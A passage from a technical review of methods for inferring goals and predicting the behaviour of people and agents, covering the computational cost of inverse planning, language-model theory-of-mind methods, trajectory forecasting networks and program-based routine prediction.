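Laidlaw and Dragan contrast their method with behaviour cloning and other imitation learning, which works well only with a lot of human data from the environment of interest. They report that their method predicts people's behaviour as well as models based on imitation learning, uses far less data, and adapts to a person within a single episode. It also worked equally well as the human model for an AI system working with a person. Since the two approaches were equally accurate, the result does not show that someone with plenty of relevant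 recordings should give up cloning. Needing less data matters most when the environment has just changed and nobody has been recorded in it yet.

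## The cost of inverse planning and how to reduce it

Making a goal model more realistic usually makes it slower. Each extra goal, belief or bias it includes adds hypotheses, and the model has to compute what an agent would do under each one. It also has to plan again whenever the environment changes, while a trained direct behaviour model makes predictions almost immediately. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) lists high computational complexity as a weakness of model-based inference and speed as a strength of prompting a language model.

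### Counting the calculations

In one sweep of value iteration, the computer checks every action in every state and each state the action might lead to. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $k$ possible results per action, planning for $G$ goals with $N$ sweeps each takes

$$G \times N \times |S| \times |A| \times k$$

small calculations. In Baker and colleagues' mazes there are up to nine actions, each with one possible result. Each sweep carries information about one step further from the goal, so longer routes need more sweeps. Suppose that 20 sweeps are enough on a 10-by-10 grid with some walls, and that a 100-by-100 grid, where routes are ten times as long, needs 200.

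| | 10-by-10 grid | 100-by-100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 900 | 90,000 |
| One goal | 18,000 | 18 million |
| Three goals | 54,000 | 54 million |
| Any square could be the goal | 1.8 million | 180 billion |

A grid ten times as wide takes 1,000 times as much work. With three goals, that comes to 54 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can still do in a second or so. Things that can change are a bigger problem than a larger grid. Ten doors that can each be open or shut multiply the number of states by 1,024, from 100 to 102,400 on the small grid, because the best move may depend on which doors are open.

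Beliefs multiply the number of states in the same way. Suppose the model records, in steps of 10%, how confident an agent is about one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a food truck is behind a building. The planner must then compute a value for every square at each of 11 confidence levels. Two unrelated facts give 121 combinations of levels, and five give 161,051.

The amount of computation multiplies again when agents reason about each other. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) use a game with ten blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and there are 45 possible pairs. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but has to infer which pair she wants. An observer inferring Bob's goal must also consider which pair Bob thinks Alice wants, which makes 2 × 45 = 90 combinations. If Alice also tried to work out what Bob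 was thinking, an observer inferring her goal could have to consider 45 × 90 = 4,050 combinations.

By the time the environment changes, the agent's past behaviour has often made most goals very improbable, so the observer can reduce computation by planning in the new environment only for the few that are still plausible. The observer still has to plan for every goal in the old environment to work out how likely the past behaviour was under each one.

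### Planning only as far as the agent does

People rarely plan a whole route before setting off, so an observer inferring their goals may not need to either. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces an algorithm based on this idea, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

SIPS assumes that the agent plans in short bursts. At the start of each burst, the simulated agent draws a random budget for how many states it can examine. It searches with a version of A*, a standard method that favours states with a low sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. The search is partly random, so the agent can overlook a good route. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again from where it ends up. With the settings in the main tests, the budget averages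 38 states.

The observer keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Each time the agent moves, SIPS extends only the plans that don't cover the new situation. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability, under that particle's plan, of what the observer saw. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the algorithm copies them and drops weaker ones. It can also propose new goals and plans, in case it has dropped the right one, though this step was not needed for the results below.

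Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with softmax goal models that used value iteration. The larger tasks had too many states for full sweeps, so value iteration updated a random sample of them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step.

| Task | Goals | States | SIPS correct | Value iteration correct | SIPS, seconds | Value iteration, seconds |
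|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Detecting computer intruders | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

In the intruder task, value iteration would take more than 30 trillion years to sweep every state once, even at a billion states per second. It did no better than guessing there or in the task with doors, where an agent needs single-use keys to reach a gem. But there is little reason to limit planning when full planning takes little compute. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, value iteration was more accurate than SIPS by this point and about 16 times as fast.

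Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran an unrealistic version of value iteration that used the agents' paths, supplied in advance, to concentrate on the states along them. After three quarters of the path, this version beat SIPS on all four tasks, so much of SIPS's advantage over ordinary value iteration comes from examining the right states. But after only a quarter of the path, SIPS did better on three of the four. SIPS places randomness in the agent's planning rather than in each step, so a few steps along a plan are strong evidence for the goal behind it.

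The same assumption helps when an agent backtracks. In one path, the agent picks up a key, seems to be heading for the yellow gem, and then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. Under softmax rationality, the return can be explained as a series of slips, and the version of value iteration that was given the path kept favouring the yellow gem. SIPS switched to the blue one, as people did. Across ten paths judged by eight people, its inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for that version of value iteration.

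Many of the agents in the accuracy tests followed SIPS's own model of planning. When five people did the tasks instead, SIPS ranked their goal first 79% of the time with the doors and 73% with the blocks, again after three quarters of the path. These results are encouraging, although the sample is small.

Like other goal models, SIPS can handle a new environment because it still has a planner. In the task with doors, SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start up and value iteration took 3,326. Value iteration was then faster per step, but it would have needed about 5,700 steps to make up the difference, and it would have to start again after any change to the map. SIPS can also predict that an agent will fail in the new environment, for example by using its only key on the wrong door.

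However, if the real agent estimates the remaining distance differently from the simulated one in the new environment, SIPS may infer the right goal but predict the wrong route. The experiments scored goal inference but did not test predictions after the environment changed.

SIPS also needs a list of goals, and its tests had at most 20. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) return to the game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Their model proposes goals that often go with what the player has already achieved, then removes those that would make the player's moves irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of goals and used a fraction of the computation.

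### Training a network on simulated planners

Another way to save time is to do the planning in advance. Jha and colleagues trained networks on the behaviour of simulated planners and kept the planner for use after training, whereas ToMnet's amortised inference uses no planner.

They trained the networks one level at a time. In the game with blocks, they first simulated Alice acting alone with many different goals and trained a network to guess her goal from her moves. They then simulated Bob, who has to infer Alice's goal, and used those games to train for the next level. When the method watches a new game, the first network proposes a few possible goals for Alice, and the planner checks how well each one explains what happened. In simplified form, a proposed goal $g$ gets the weight

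$$w(g) \propto \frac{P(g)\,P(D \mid g, E)}{q(g \mid D)},$$

where $q(g \mid D)$ is the probability that the network proposes it. Dividing by $q$ stops a goal from gaining weight merely because the network proposes it often.

Using 6 of the 90 combinations, the method inferred Bob's intention about as accurately as exact inference over all of them. The network guessed Alice's goal correctly only about 17% of the time, but that was enough because its proposals just had to be better than random choice, which would be right 2% of the time. The same planner with random proposals did much worse, as did a ToMnet trained to infer Bob's goal.

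The shopper example shows why the planner's check matters and where it can fail. Suppose a man is equally likely to prefer the grocer or the bakery, and a network has been trained only on simulations of the original street. After one right turn there, the probability that he prefers the grocer is 0.997, and the network learns this. The shops then swap sides, and a new customer turns right. On the new street, a man who prefers the grocer would turn right with probability 0.12, and one who prefers the bakery would do so with probability 0.998. The correct probability that the new customer prefers the grocer is therefore 0.11, but the network still gives 0.997.

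A planner running on the new street would correct this, but only if the network proposes the bakery, because the planner can reject bad proposals but can't add missing ones. The network proposes the bakery in 0.28% of draws, so there is a 76% chance that 100 draws won't include it. Drawing a tenth of the proposals evenly from all the goals reduces that chance to about 0.5%. With two goals it would be simpler to check both, but this precaution is useful when there are thousands.

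Jha and colleagues did test their method in situations missing from its training. The task was to predict each car's next action at a simulated junction, where drivers can't see everything and may honk if another driver seems unaware of a car. The researchers trained the networks on scenes with three attentive drivers, then tested the method on scenes with a fourth car or with one of the three drivers ignoring the others. In both cases, the method still did clearly better than ToMnet and random proposals. In ordinary scenes, it needed 9 hypotheses to come close to the accuracy of exact inference with 72, while ToMnet became less accurate as the cars got closer together and never correctly predicted a honk.

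This supports checking proposals with a planner in the new scene, since ToMnet had no planner to check its predictions. But the changes were modest, and most drivers still acted according to the planner the method used for scoring. The test does not show what would happen with real drivers or a different road layout.

The method also moves some of the computation to training. Jha and colleagues used exact inference to generate training games, so the network saves computation overall only if the observer has many predictions to make. Moving computation to training can be worthwhile when decisions have to be fast. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) trains a network to infer what an opponent wants. The network draws 1,000 samples of the opponent's possible objectives in about 7 milliseconds, not counting the planning that follows, and avoids the heavy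 optimisation that earlier methods did during play.

### Using a language model

Language models contain a lot of information about what people tend to do. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses one in place of the planner. The paper's benchmark has 600 questions, based on video and text, about simulated people looking for things in apartments. Each question involves choosing the more probable of two statements about the person's goal or belief.

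Their method, BIP-ALM, first turns the video and text into a list of facts and actions. It tracks where the person could still believe the object is, crossing off places as the person looks in them. For each of the two statements, it gives the language model the facts, the goal and the belief, and reads off the probability of the action the person took. It multiplies these probabilities over all the steps to compare the two statements. For example, a woman looking for a water glass is about to open a microwave with no glass in it. The language model makes this action 1.82 times as probable if she believes there is a glass inside.

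The question supplies the hypotheses, so BIP-ALM does not need to generate any. It reduces computation by replacing the planner with a fairly small language model. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned this model on 20,000 examples of simulated people's actions, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. They also tested the method on three real people, who each controlled a figure in simulated apartments. The two apartments in this test had not appeared in training.

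| Method | Simulated people | Real people, new apartments |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4V | 44.0% | 48.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 93% on a sample of the main questions. BIP-ALM did as well in the new apartments as in the main test, which is evidence that its shortcut transfers to new layouts. But the new test had only 120 questions, and the apartments came from the same simulator, with similar cupboards and objects. No planner checked the language model's probabilities in the new apartments. Jin and colleagues report that these probabilities were sometimes wrong because the language model planned badly, and that the method struggled when the answer depended on the path a person was taking through a room.

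The comparison with GPT-4 also depends on the prompt. With text alone, GPT-4 scored 48.0% with no examples and 66.2% with two, compared with 70.5% for BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2. Without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM scored 60.5%. The inverse-planning structure therefore helped less than the main comparison suggests.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for nearly every step. The language model extracts the events from a story, selects the relevant mental states, proposes possible goals and beliefs, and estimates every probability used in Bayes' rule. AutoToM starts with a small Bayesian model of the last moment in the story. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a goal, a belief or an earlier moment to that model and recomputes the answer.

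In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, and then a monkey damages them without her noticing. AutoToM's first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. After AutoToM adds her goal and her action (she starts arranging the roses), the probability rises to 0.97.

The stopping rule rewards certainty and penalises complexity:

$$U = -H - \alpha M.$$

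Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all options are equally probable, $M$ is the number of mental states in the model, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. With two options and three mental states, AutoToM stops once it gives either option a probability of about two thirds. This saves computation, but the search can stop early on a wrong answer if the language model's estimates of what people would do in a new environment are confident but wrong.

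AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4% when asked the questions directly. A version with hand-specified mental states scored 82.7%, so automating the choice of mental states reduced accuracy only slightly. Each question took about 30 calls to the language model and 11,300 tokens (units of text). Without the step that discards improbable hypotheses early, AutoToM used 53% more tokens and was no more accurate.

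The gain was much smaller on the questions closest to forecasting. The BigToM benchmark includes "forward" questions about what a person will believe or do after certain events. On these, AutoToM averaged 92.5% and GPT-4o 92.3%. AutoToM did better when the person had a false belief and worse when the belief was true. Its advantage on BigToM came from questions about what someone must have believed, given what they did. Zhang and colleagues used language models available by early 2025, and the gap may differ with current ones.

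AutoToM can accept a description of almost any new environment, so it is far more flexible than a method tied to one simulator. But its language model both proposes and scores the hypotheses, so the same misunderstanding can affect both steps. A stronger test would be to move walls or lock doors so that the obvious route no longer works, then compare the language model's action probabilities with a planner's.

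*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a format that would make this comparison easy. The language model receives a formal description of the available actions, the starting state, the observed actions and a list of possible goals, and scores each goal from 0 to 1. The description is in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which SIPS also uses and standard planners can read. An observer could therefore use the language model to choose a few likely goals and run a planner only for those.

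## Neural predictors with a built-in goal variable

Forecasters for pedestrians and traffic often split the problem where a goal model does, between where someone is going and how they will get there. They usually train a neural network for each half. If $g$ is a possible destination, the forecast is

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{scene}, \text{past}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{scene}, \text{past})\; P(\text{path} \mid g, \text{scene}, \text{past}).$$

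Here $g$ is a latent goal variable, an unobserved variable inside the predictor that stands for where the agent is heading. The equation holds for any variable, so writing a forecast this way doesn't make $g$ a goal.

In inverse planning, a planner supplies the second factor, so the forecast adjusts to a new obstacle on the map. A network adjusts only if it learned to do so in training. For the cyclist after the flood, the planner's forecast for the hill was 0.78. Suppose a path network starts from the same goal probabilities but was trained only on days when the towpath was open. It may still give a 95% probability that she goes left, whether she wants the library or the water, which leaves 0.05 for the hill. If she takes the hill, the planner's log loss is 0.25 and the network's is 3.00, even though both gave her goals the same probabilities.

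The first factor differs too, because these networks typically receive a few seconds of movement in the present scene, not the same person's behaviour in other places. They transfer knowledge of how people in general behave in such scenes, whereas ToMnet's embeddings transfer information about a particular agent.

### Choosing an endpoint and then a path

*TNT* (2020), from Waymo and Google Research, forecasts three seconds of a car's movement from the previous two seconds and a map. The program places about 1,000 candidate points along the centre lines of nearby lanes. One network estimates how likely the car is to be at each point in three seconds' time and slightly corrects the point's location. A second network draws one path to each of the 50 most probable points. A third network scores the paths, and the program keeps six that are clearly different. Every step is learned except placing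 the candidates and discarding near-duplicates.

During training, the path network receives the car's true final position. The survey *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes the same practice for the family of models that predict an endpoint first. The path network is therefore trained only on endpoints that someone reached, with the routes they took.

Researchers usually score a predictor on the best of several forecasts. The final error is the distance between the agent's true last position and the nearest forecast of it, and the average error is the distance between the true and forecast positions, averaged along the best path. Neither measure penalises a predictor for also forecasting absurd paths.

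With 50 candidates, TNT's final error was 0.533 metres before the second network generated the paths and 0.534 afterwards, so the paths end at their assigned targets. With six forecasts, the error was 1.29 metres, compared with 1.68 and 1.77 for two other models rebuilt to use the same map-reading network. But those models differed from TNT in other ways besides lacking targets, and the paper doesn't include a version of TNT without them.

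There are few ways to reach a given point in three seconds, but more over a longer period. In *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*, Mangalam, An and colleagues (2020) forecast up to a minute of movement for pedestrians filmed from above. Their model, Y-net, labels each part of the scene as pavement, road, tree and so on. One network then produces two heatmaps, one of possible final positions and one of possible positions halfway there, and a second network fills in the path.

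Y-net's prediction of the halfway point is only partly learned, because it multiplies the network's heatmap by a bell-shaped prior centred on the straight line to the sampled goal. Without this prior, the average error over 30 seconds rose from 52.3 to 65.0 pixels, while the final error stayed the same. The prior helps because people mostly walk fairly directly, but it would make forecasts of long detours worse. Its width across the line is a sixth of the distance to the goal. If that width is a standard deviation and the goal is 60 metres away, a point 30 metres to the side, such as a gap in a fence, gets about 1% of the weight of a point on the line. The network's heatmap would have to be more than 90 times higher at the gap than on the line to make up for this.

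Y-net was tested on university campus scenes that were all absent from its training data. With improved sampling of goals, its average error over 30 seconds was 47.9 pixels. PECNet, the model from *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020), also predicts an endpoint first and had an error of 72.2 pixels, while Social GAN, which generates the path step by step, had an error of 155.3. None of these comparisons is between networks that differ only in whether they predict a goal. PECNet does not use the scene image, which probably explains part of the gap between its error and Y-net's.

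How a model handles time also affects its accuracy. When Mangalam and colleagues trained PECNet on five-second forecasts and fed it its own predictions to reach 30 seconds, its average error was 261.3 pixels. Its errors compounded, as they do in cloned policies, even with an endpoint every five seconds.

### Supplying the goal

A self-driving car's software already has the car's destination, but it needs a forecast of how other drivers will respond on the way there. *PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) therefore supplies the goal for one car and leaves out the first factor.

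They train a network on recorded traffic to model up to five cars together. At each step, each car has some hidden random numbers that stand for its driver's choices. Given a goal $\mathcal{G}$ for car 1, an optimiser adjusts car 1's numbers to maximise

$$\log q(S) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid S),$$

averaged over the other drivers' possible choices. Here $S$ is the movement of all the cars, $q(S)$ is its probability under the learned traffic model, and $p(\mathcal{G} \mid S)$ is high when car 1 ends near its goal. The plan is computed afresh each time, but it relies on a learned model of how people drive. A new obstacle changes the plan only if that model makes driving into it improbable.

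In the tests, the goal was the position car 1 actually reached. The table shows the mean squared error of the best of 12 forecasts, for car 1 and for the car nearest to it.

| Data | Car 1, no goal | Car 1, goal given | Nearest car, no goal | Nearest car, goal given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, two cars | 0.196 | 0.055 | 0.478 | 0.426 |
| Simulator, five cars | 0.340 | 0.066 | 0.759 | 0.741 |
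| Real traffic, two cars | 0.955 | 0.158 | 1.233 | 0.871 |
| Real traffic, five cars | 1.861 | 0.149 | 2.369 | 2.324 |

Car 1's improvement is expected because the model was given the car's final position, so the nearest car is the better test. The forecast error for that car fell by 29% in real traffic with two cars modelled, but by only 2% with five, which is well within the margin of error. Rhinehart and colleagues also added a goal to an older model, DESIRE, in a simpler way. In real traffic with two cars, this improved the forecast for car 1 but more than doubled the error for the other car, from 3.6 to 8.6.

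Rhinehart and colleagues ran their simulator tests with goals in the town where the model had trained. They also tested the model in an unfamiliar town, but without giving it goals.

### Planning on a learned reward map

Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, keep a real planner in the middle of the system. They lay a 25-by-25 grid over the scene. A network gives each cell one reward for passing through it and another for stopping there, based on the nearby part of the image, the agent's speed and the cell's position. A form of value iteration then computes a policy under which

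$$P(\text{route}) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i r_{\text{path}}(s_i) + r_{\text{goal}}(s_{\text{end}})\right).$$

This gives probabilities for destinations and routes together. The program samples many routes, and another network turns each into a series of timed positions, since a route on a grid does not specify how fast the agent moves. The method learns the rewards and the timing, and computes the routes.

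Suppose two routes lead to the same gate, with total rewards of −3 and −5, and the planner gives the first a probability of 0.88. If a skip then blocks the first route and the network lowers the reward of that cell from −0.5 to −10, the route's total falls to −12.5 and the planner gives the second route a probability above 0.999. But if the network was not trained on skips and classifies this one as pavement, the rewards and the forecast stay the same. The planner is built to adjust to obstacles, but it can do so only after a learned component has recognised them.

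Deo and Trivedi also tested three reduced versions of the model. The first replaced the rewards and the planner with a behaviour-cloned policy that chooses a direction in each cell. The second had no routes and used random numbers to vary its forecasts. The third kept the planned routes but assumed constant speed. The campus figures are for the best of 20 forecasts and the city figures are for the best of ten.

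| Version | Campus, average error (pixels) | Campus, points off the path | City, average error (metres) | City, points off the road | City, cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10.97 | 6% | 1.16 | 3% | 46% |
| Cloned routes | 11.56 | 6% | 1.15 | 4% | 49% |
| No routes | 12.17 | 11% | 1.27 | 10% | 63% |
| Constant speed | 16.10 | 9% | 4.05 | 2% | 92% |

This is closer to a controlled comparison of a goal model and a direct one than the other results here. In city traffic, having a route helped, but a cloned route was as accurate as a planned one. On campus, where all the test scenes were new, cloning the route gave about half of the improvement and planning it with rewards gave the rest. That fits the idea that rewards transfer better than policies, although the gap is only about half a pixel on an error of about eleven pixels, and the paper gives no margins of error.

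Planning did not guarantee the best forecast either. On a mostly pedestrian subset of the campus data, Y-net had an average error of 7.85 pixels, compared with 8.76 for Deo and Trivedi's planning model and 9.96 for PECNet. Y-net's learned path network, with its preference for straight lines, was enough to predict ordinary walks through new scenes, but neither test included unusual obstacles.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

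Recent predictors still use explicit endpoints. *SpecFlow* (2026) proposes 20 endpoints for each agent but passes only the highest-scoring one to its path generator, so it uses a single guess instead of summing over goals. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) uses endpoints in driving. The *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) calls its endpoint the pedestrian's intent, but predicts it from features of past movement and a set of learned queries. A newly locked door would therefore affect the predicted intent only after it affected how the person walked.

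*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continues PRECOG's approach by forecasting the surrounding agents separately for each movement the self-driving car might make. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) instead generates alternative futures, called "modes", one after another.

*Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also builds on the planner that used a learned reward map. It learns rewards for a grid, samples routes from the resulting policy and uses them to guide a newer path network. With six forecasts, the final error on validation data was 1.01 metres. Replacing the reward component with an ordinary attention layer raised the error to 1.49 metres, and removing the component raised it to 2.19 metres.

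These figures probably exaggerate the value of inferring rewards, because the version without the component is unusually weak. On the benchmark's test set, HiVT, which predicts paths directly, had a final error of 1.17 metres, slightly lower than the 1.20 metres of Pei and colleagues' full model. Their model assigned probabilities better, with a Brier score of 0.62 compared with 0.67 for HiVT. The score here is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave its best forecast, so lower is better.

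Another of their experiments suggests that the routes help the model judge which of its forecasts is right. The model had to forecast three seconds ahead, but its reward component could learn from either three or six seconds of each car's recorded future. Learning from six seconds improved the Brier score, which reflects this judgement, from 0.617 to 0.603 and left the final error almost unchanged.

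*Gaze2HOI* (2026) predicts how a person's hand will move an object. Its forecasts ended with the object in the right place in 19% of cases when the model had no intention or destination, 45% when it used predicted ones and 96% when it received the true ones. Most of the error in the second case therefore comes from mistakes in predicting the intention and destination. The researchers used the same trained weights throughout and did not train a network to work without intentions, so the 19% is not a fair score for a model that predicts behaviour directly.

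### Does the variable act as a goal?

TNT's "target" is the car's position after three seconds, which partly reflects its speed and route. A driver rarely wants to be at a particular spot in the road in three seconds' time. Spacing the candidate points one metre apart instead of five reduced the final error from 1.55 to 1.29 metres, although a few metres along a lane make no difference to what the driver wants.

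This matters when the route changes. Half a minute after the fork, the cyclist is normally on the towpath, but after the flood she is on the hill, still heading for her goal, the library. Because her endpoint has changed, the network that predicts endpoints has to account for the new route, which the planner was supposed to do. An endpoint works more like a goal when the forecast is long enough to include the arrival.

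An endpoint network could also do well by learning where people usually end up. To test for this, researchers could fence off the usual route across a square but leave the exit open, and allow enough time for people to reach it by a longer route. If the variable acts as a goal, the exit should remain probable unless the detour is long enough to put people off, and the predicted paths should go around the fence. Predicted paths through the fence would show that the second factor had memorised routes. If the forecast switched to another exit on an open path, the variable would be closer to a direction of travel. As a control, researchers should also close the exit itself, which ought to make it improbable.

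*CausalDriveBench* (2026) has questions of roughly this form for models that drive a car. In one, the car has been told to turn left, a pedestrian steps onto the crossing in its way, and the model has to give the new path. The destination stays the same while the conditions on the route change.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) edits hazards into the path of such models and compares their plans before and after. One of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, planned paths that led to a collision in more than half of the cases, even when explicitly instructed to stop immediately. These models plan for their own car and don't forecast other people's movements, and the hazards are very close. But the result shows that a learned path generator can fail to respond to an obstacle even when given the right instruction.

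*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) introduced a way to redraw the road ahead of a car, which *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) used to add turns to roads from two datasets. On the altered roads from one dataset, nuScenes, off-road error rose from 2.73 to 8.89 for the predictor Wayformer and from 1.93 to 4.69 for the predictor Autobots. Penalising off-road forecasts during training lowered these errors to 7.41 and 3.34, still well above those on the original roads. The results show that learned predictors do worse on unfamiliar roads. But because bending a road moves the car's endpoint as well as its route, they don't show how much of the error comes from failing to find the new route and how much from failing to find the new endpoint.

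## Predicting routines with short programs

A guard walks back and forth along a fence, turning round at each end. A goal model can explain this only with a goal that changes at every turn, and a tally of his steps gives left and right about equal probability. The rule "keep going until something blocks the way, then turn round" predicts nearly every step, and it still works on a longer fence.

A rule like this, written as a computer program, is a direct behaviour model, since it contains no reward function and does not plan. But it has more structure than a tally or a fixed habit of turning right, because it can respond to the surroundings and keep track of things such as which way the guard is walking. Computer scientists call this kind of program a finite state machine. It has a short list of internal states (here "walking left" and "walking right"), a starting state, a rule for choosing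 actions and a rule for moving between states.

### How ROTE finds a program

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), which infers such programs from a few observed steps. A language model receives the agent's past situations and actions and writes a Python program that could have produced those actions. It does this 30 times. It is prompted to keep the programs short and to assume that the agent follows fixed rules, even if the agent really plans.

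ROTE then scores the programs. Each program picks one action in each observed situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides the error rate $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions. If program $\lambda$ disagrees with the agent on $m$ of $n$ observed steps, and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$P(\lambda \mid D) \propto P(\lambda)\,(1-\epsilon)^{\,n-m}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{|A|-1}\right)^{m}.$$

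The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, so longer programs tend to start with less weight.

Suppose there are six actions and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The action the program picks has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.02, so every extra mismatch makes a program 45 times less probable. With equal priors, a program with one mismatch is about 2,000 times as probable as a program with three. Softmax rationality makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but this rule gives every mistake the same probability.

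If a program gets none of 20 observed steps right, ROTE discards it and has the language model write another, up to twice. These replacements helped mainly when ROTE started with few programs. ROTE then runs the remaining programs in the current situation, weights each program's chosen action by the program's posterior probability, and forecasts the action with the most total weight. This is the same calculation as the goal model's posterior predictive, with programs in place of reward functions and a planner. Jha and colleagues found no appreciable difference between keeping the best program, the best ten and all 30, so a single program probably determines most forecasts.

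Writing the programs takes time, so ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning or asking a language model directly when predicting a single step. But the programs run very fast. On a single graphics processor, ROTE's running time grew far more slowly with the number of predicted steps than that of methods that call a language model at every step.

### Ten scripts, played by programs and by people

The main tests used a 10-by-10 gridworld with walls and coloured blocks. An agent can move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten agents by hand, and ROTE had no access to their code. Seven patrol the grid in some pattern, such as clockwise around the edge or back and forth along a row. One cycles between blocks of three colours. The last two search for the shortest path to a block and carry the block somewhere.

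Ten people then acted out their own interpretations of the same ten scripts, for 30 steps each. Their behaviour was noisier but not spontaneous, because each player was following an assigned routine. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this play and predicted the next five, which gave a human score to compare with ROTE's.

The table shows the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly over about ten future steps, with three small language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. Guessing at random among six actions would score 17%. "Direct prompting" means asking the language model for the next action. AutoToM, the inverse-planning method, has a language model propose and score goals and beliefs. In the different versions of ROTE, the language model writes code after a hint that the agent is a state machine, follows a definition of the states, spells out a strict state machine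 first, or describes the behaviour in words first.

| Method | Scripts, DeepSeek-Coder | Scripts, DeepSeek | Scripts, Llama | People, DeepSeek-Coder | People, DeepSeek | People, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 |
| Direct prompting | 31.0 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| ROTE, hint only | 47.9 | 31.2 | 47.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 | 30.5 |
| ROTE, states defined | 43.6 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 20.4 | 26.6 |
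| ROTE, strict state machine | 45.7 | 29.8 | 39.0 | 30.4 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| ROTE, description first | 52.2 | 27.1 | 46.8 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 32.7 |

ROTE clearly did better than direct prompting with two of the three language models, and direct prompting was no better than guessing when people were playing. With the third, the general DeepSeek model, ROTE's advantage mostly disappeared, so the method depends on a language model that writes usable code. Behaviour cloning also did significantly worse than ROTE, even though it was trained on other recordings of the same ten scripts.

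These scores are weak evidence about inverse planning. AutoToM's zeros are far below chance, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers with those two models. Zhang and colleagues had tested it with GPT-4o, a much stronger model. A better comparison would have been a goal model with an ordinary planner, which can find routes on a 10-by-10 grid in a fraction of a second.

Patrols are also easy to predict by repetition. An agent walking back and forth along an open row of ten squares makes nine moves in each direction. A rule that always repeats the last action would predict the next step correctly 89% of the time. If it predicted the next ten steps at once, it would get 41% of them right on average. Jha and colleagues did not include such a rule among their baselines, but they did test whether ROTE was more accurate when agents repeated themselves. Its accuracy had a correlation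 of 0.06 with repeated actions and 0.30 with revisited states. They call both correlations extremely low, but given the second, some of ROTE's success could still come from repetition.

They also report that, on average, ROTE predicts people's behaviour as accurately as people do. However, the human predictors had watched three extra recordings of each agent and predicted only half as far ahead. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive scripts, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting players who were moving all the pink blocks to a corner or patrolling clockwise. The language model sometimes missed even a simple routine. In one published example, it described a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

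### Moving the programs to a new layout

In the transfer test, ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 steps on one layout. Jha and colleagues then moved the same agent to a different layout, where ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions using the programs and weights from the first layout, without updating them. ROTE was less accurate than on the original layout, but significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning, direct prompting and AutoToM.

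A patrol program transfers well because, like "keep to the left-hand wall", it refers to walls rather than particular squares. But the agents in this test suited ROTE, much as those in AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark suited a planner. All ten were programs, so the hypotheses ROTE searches included the correct one for each, and eight of them followed a patrol or a cycle. The test did not include the human players, so it does not show that a program inferred from a person's behaviour works in a new environment.

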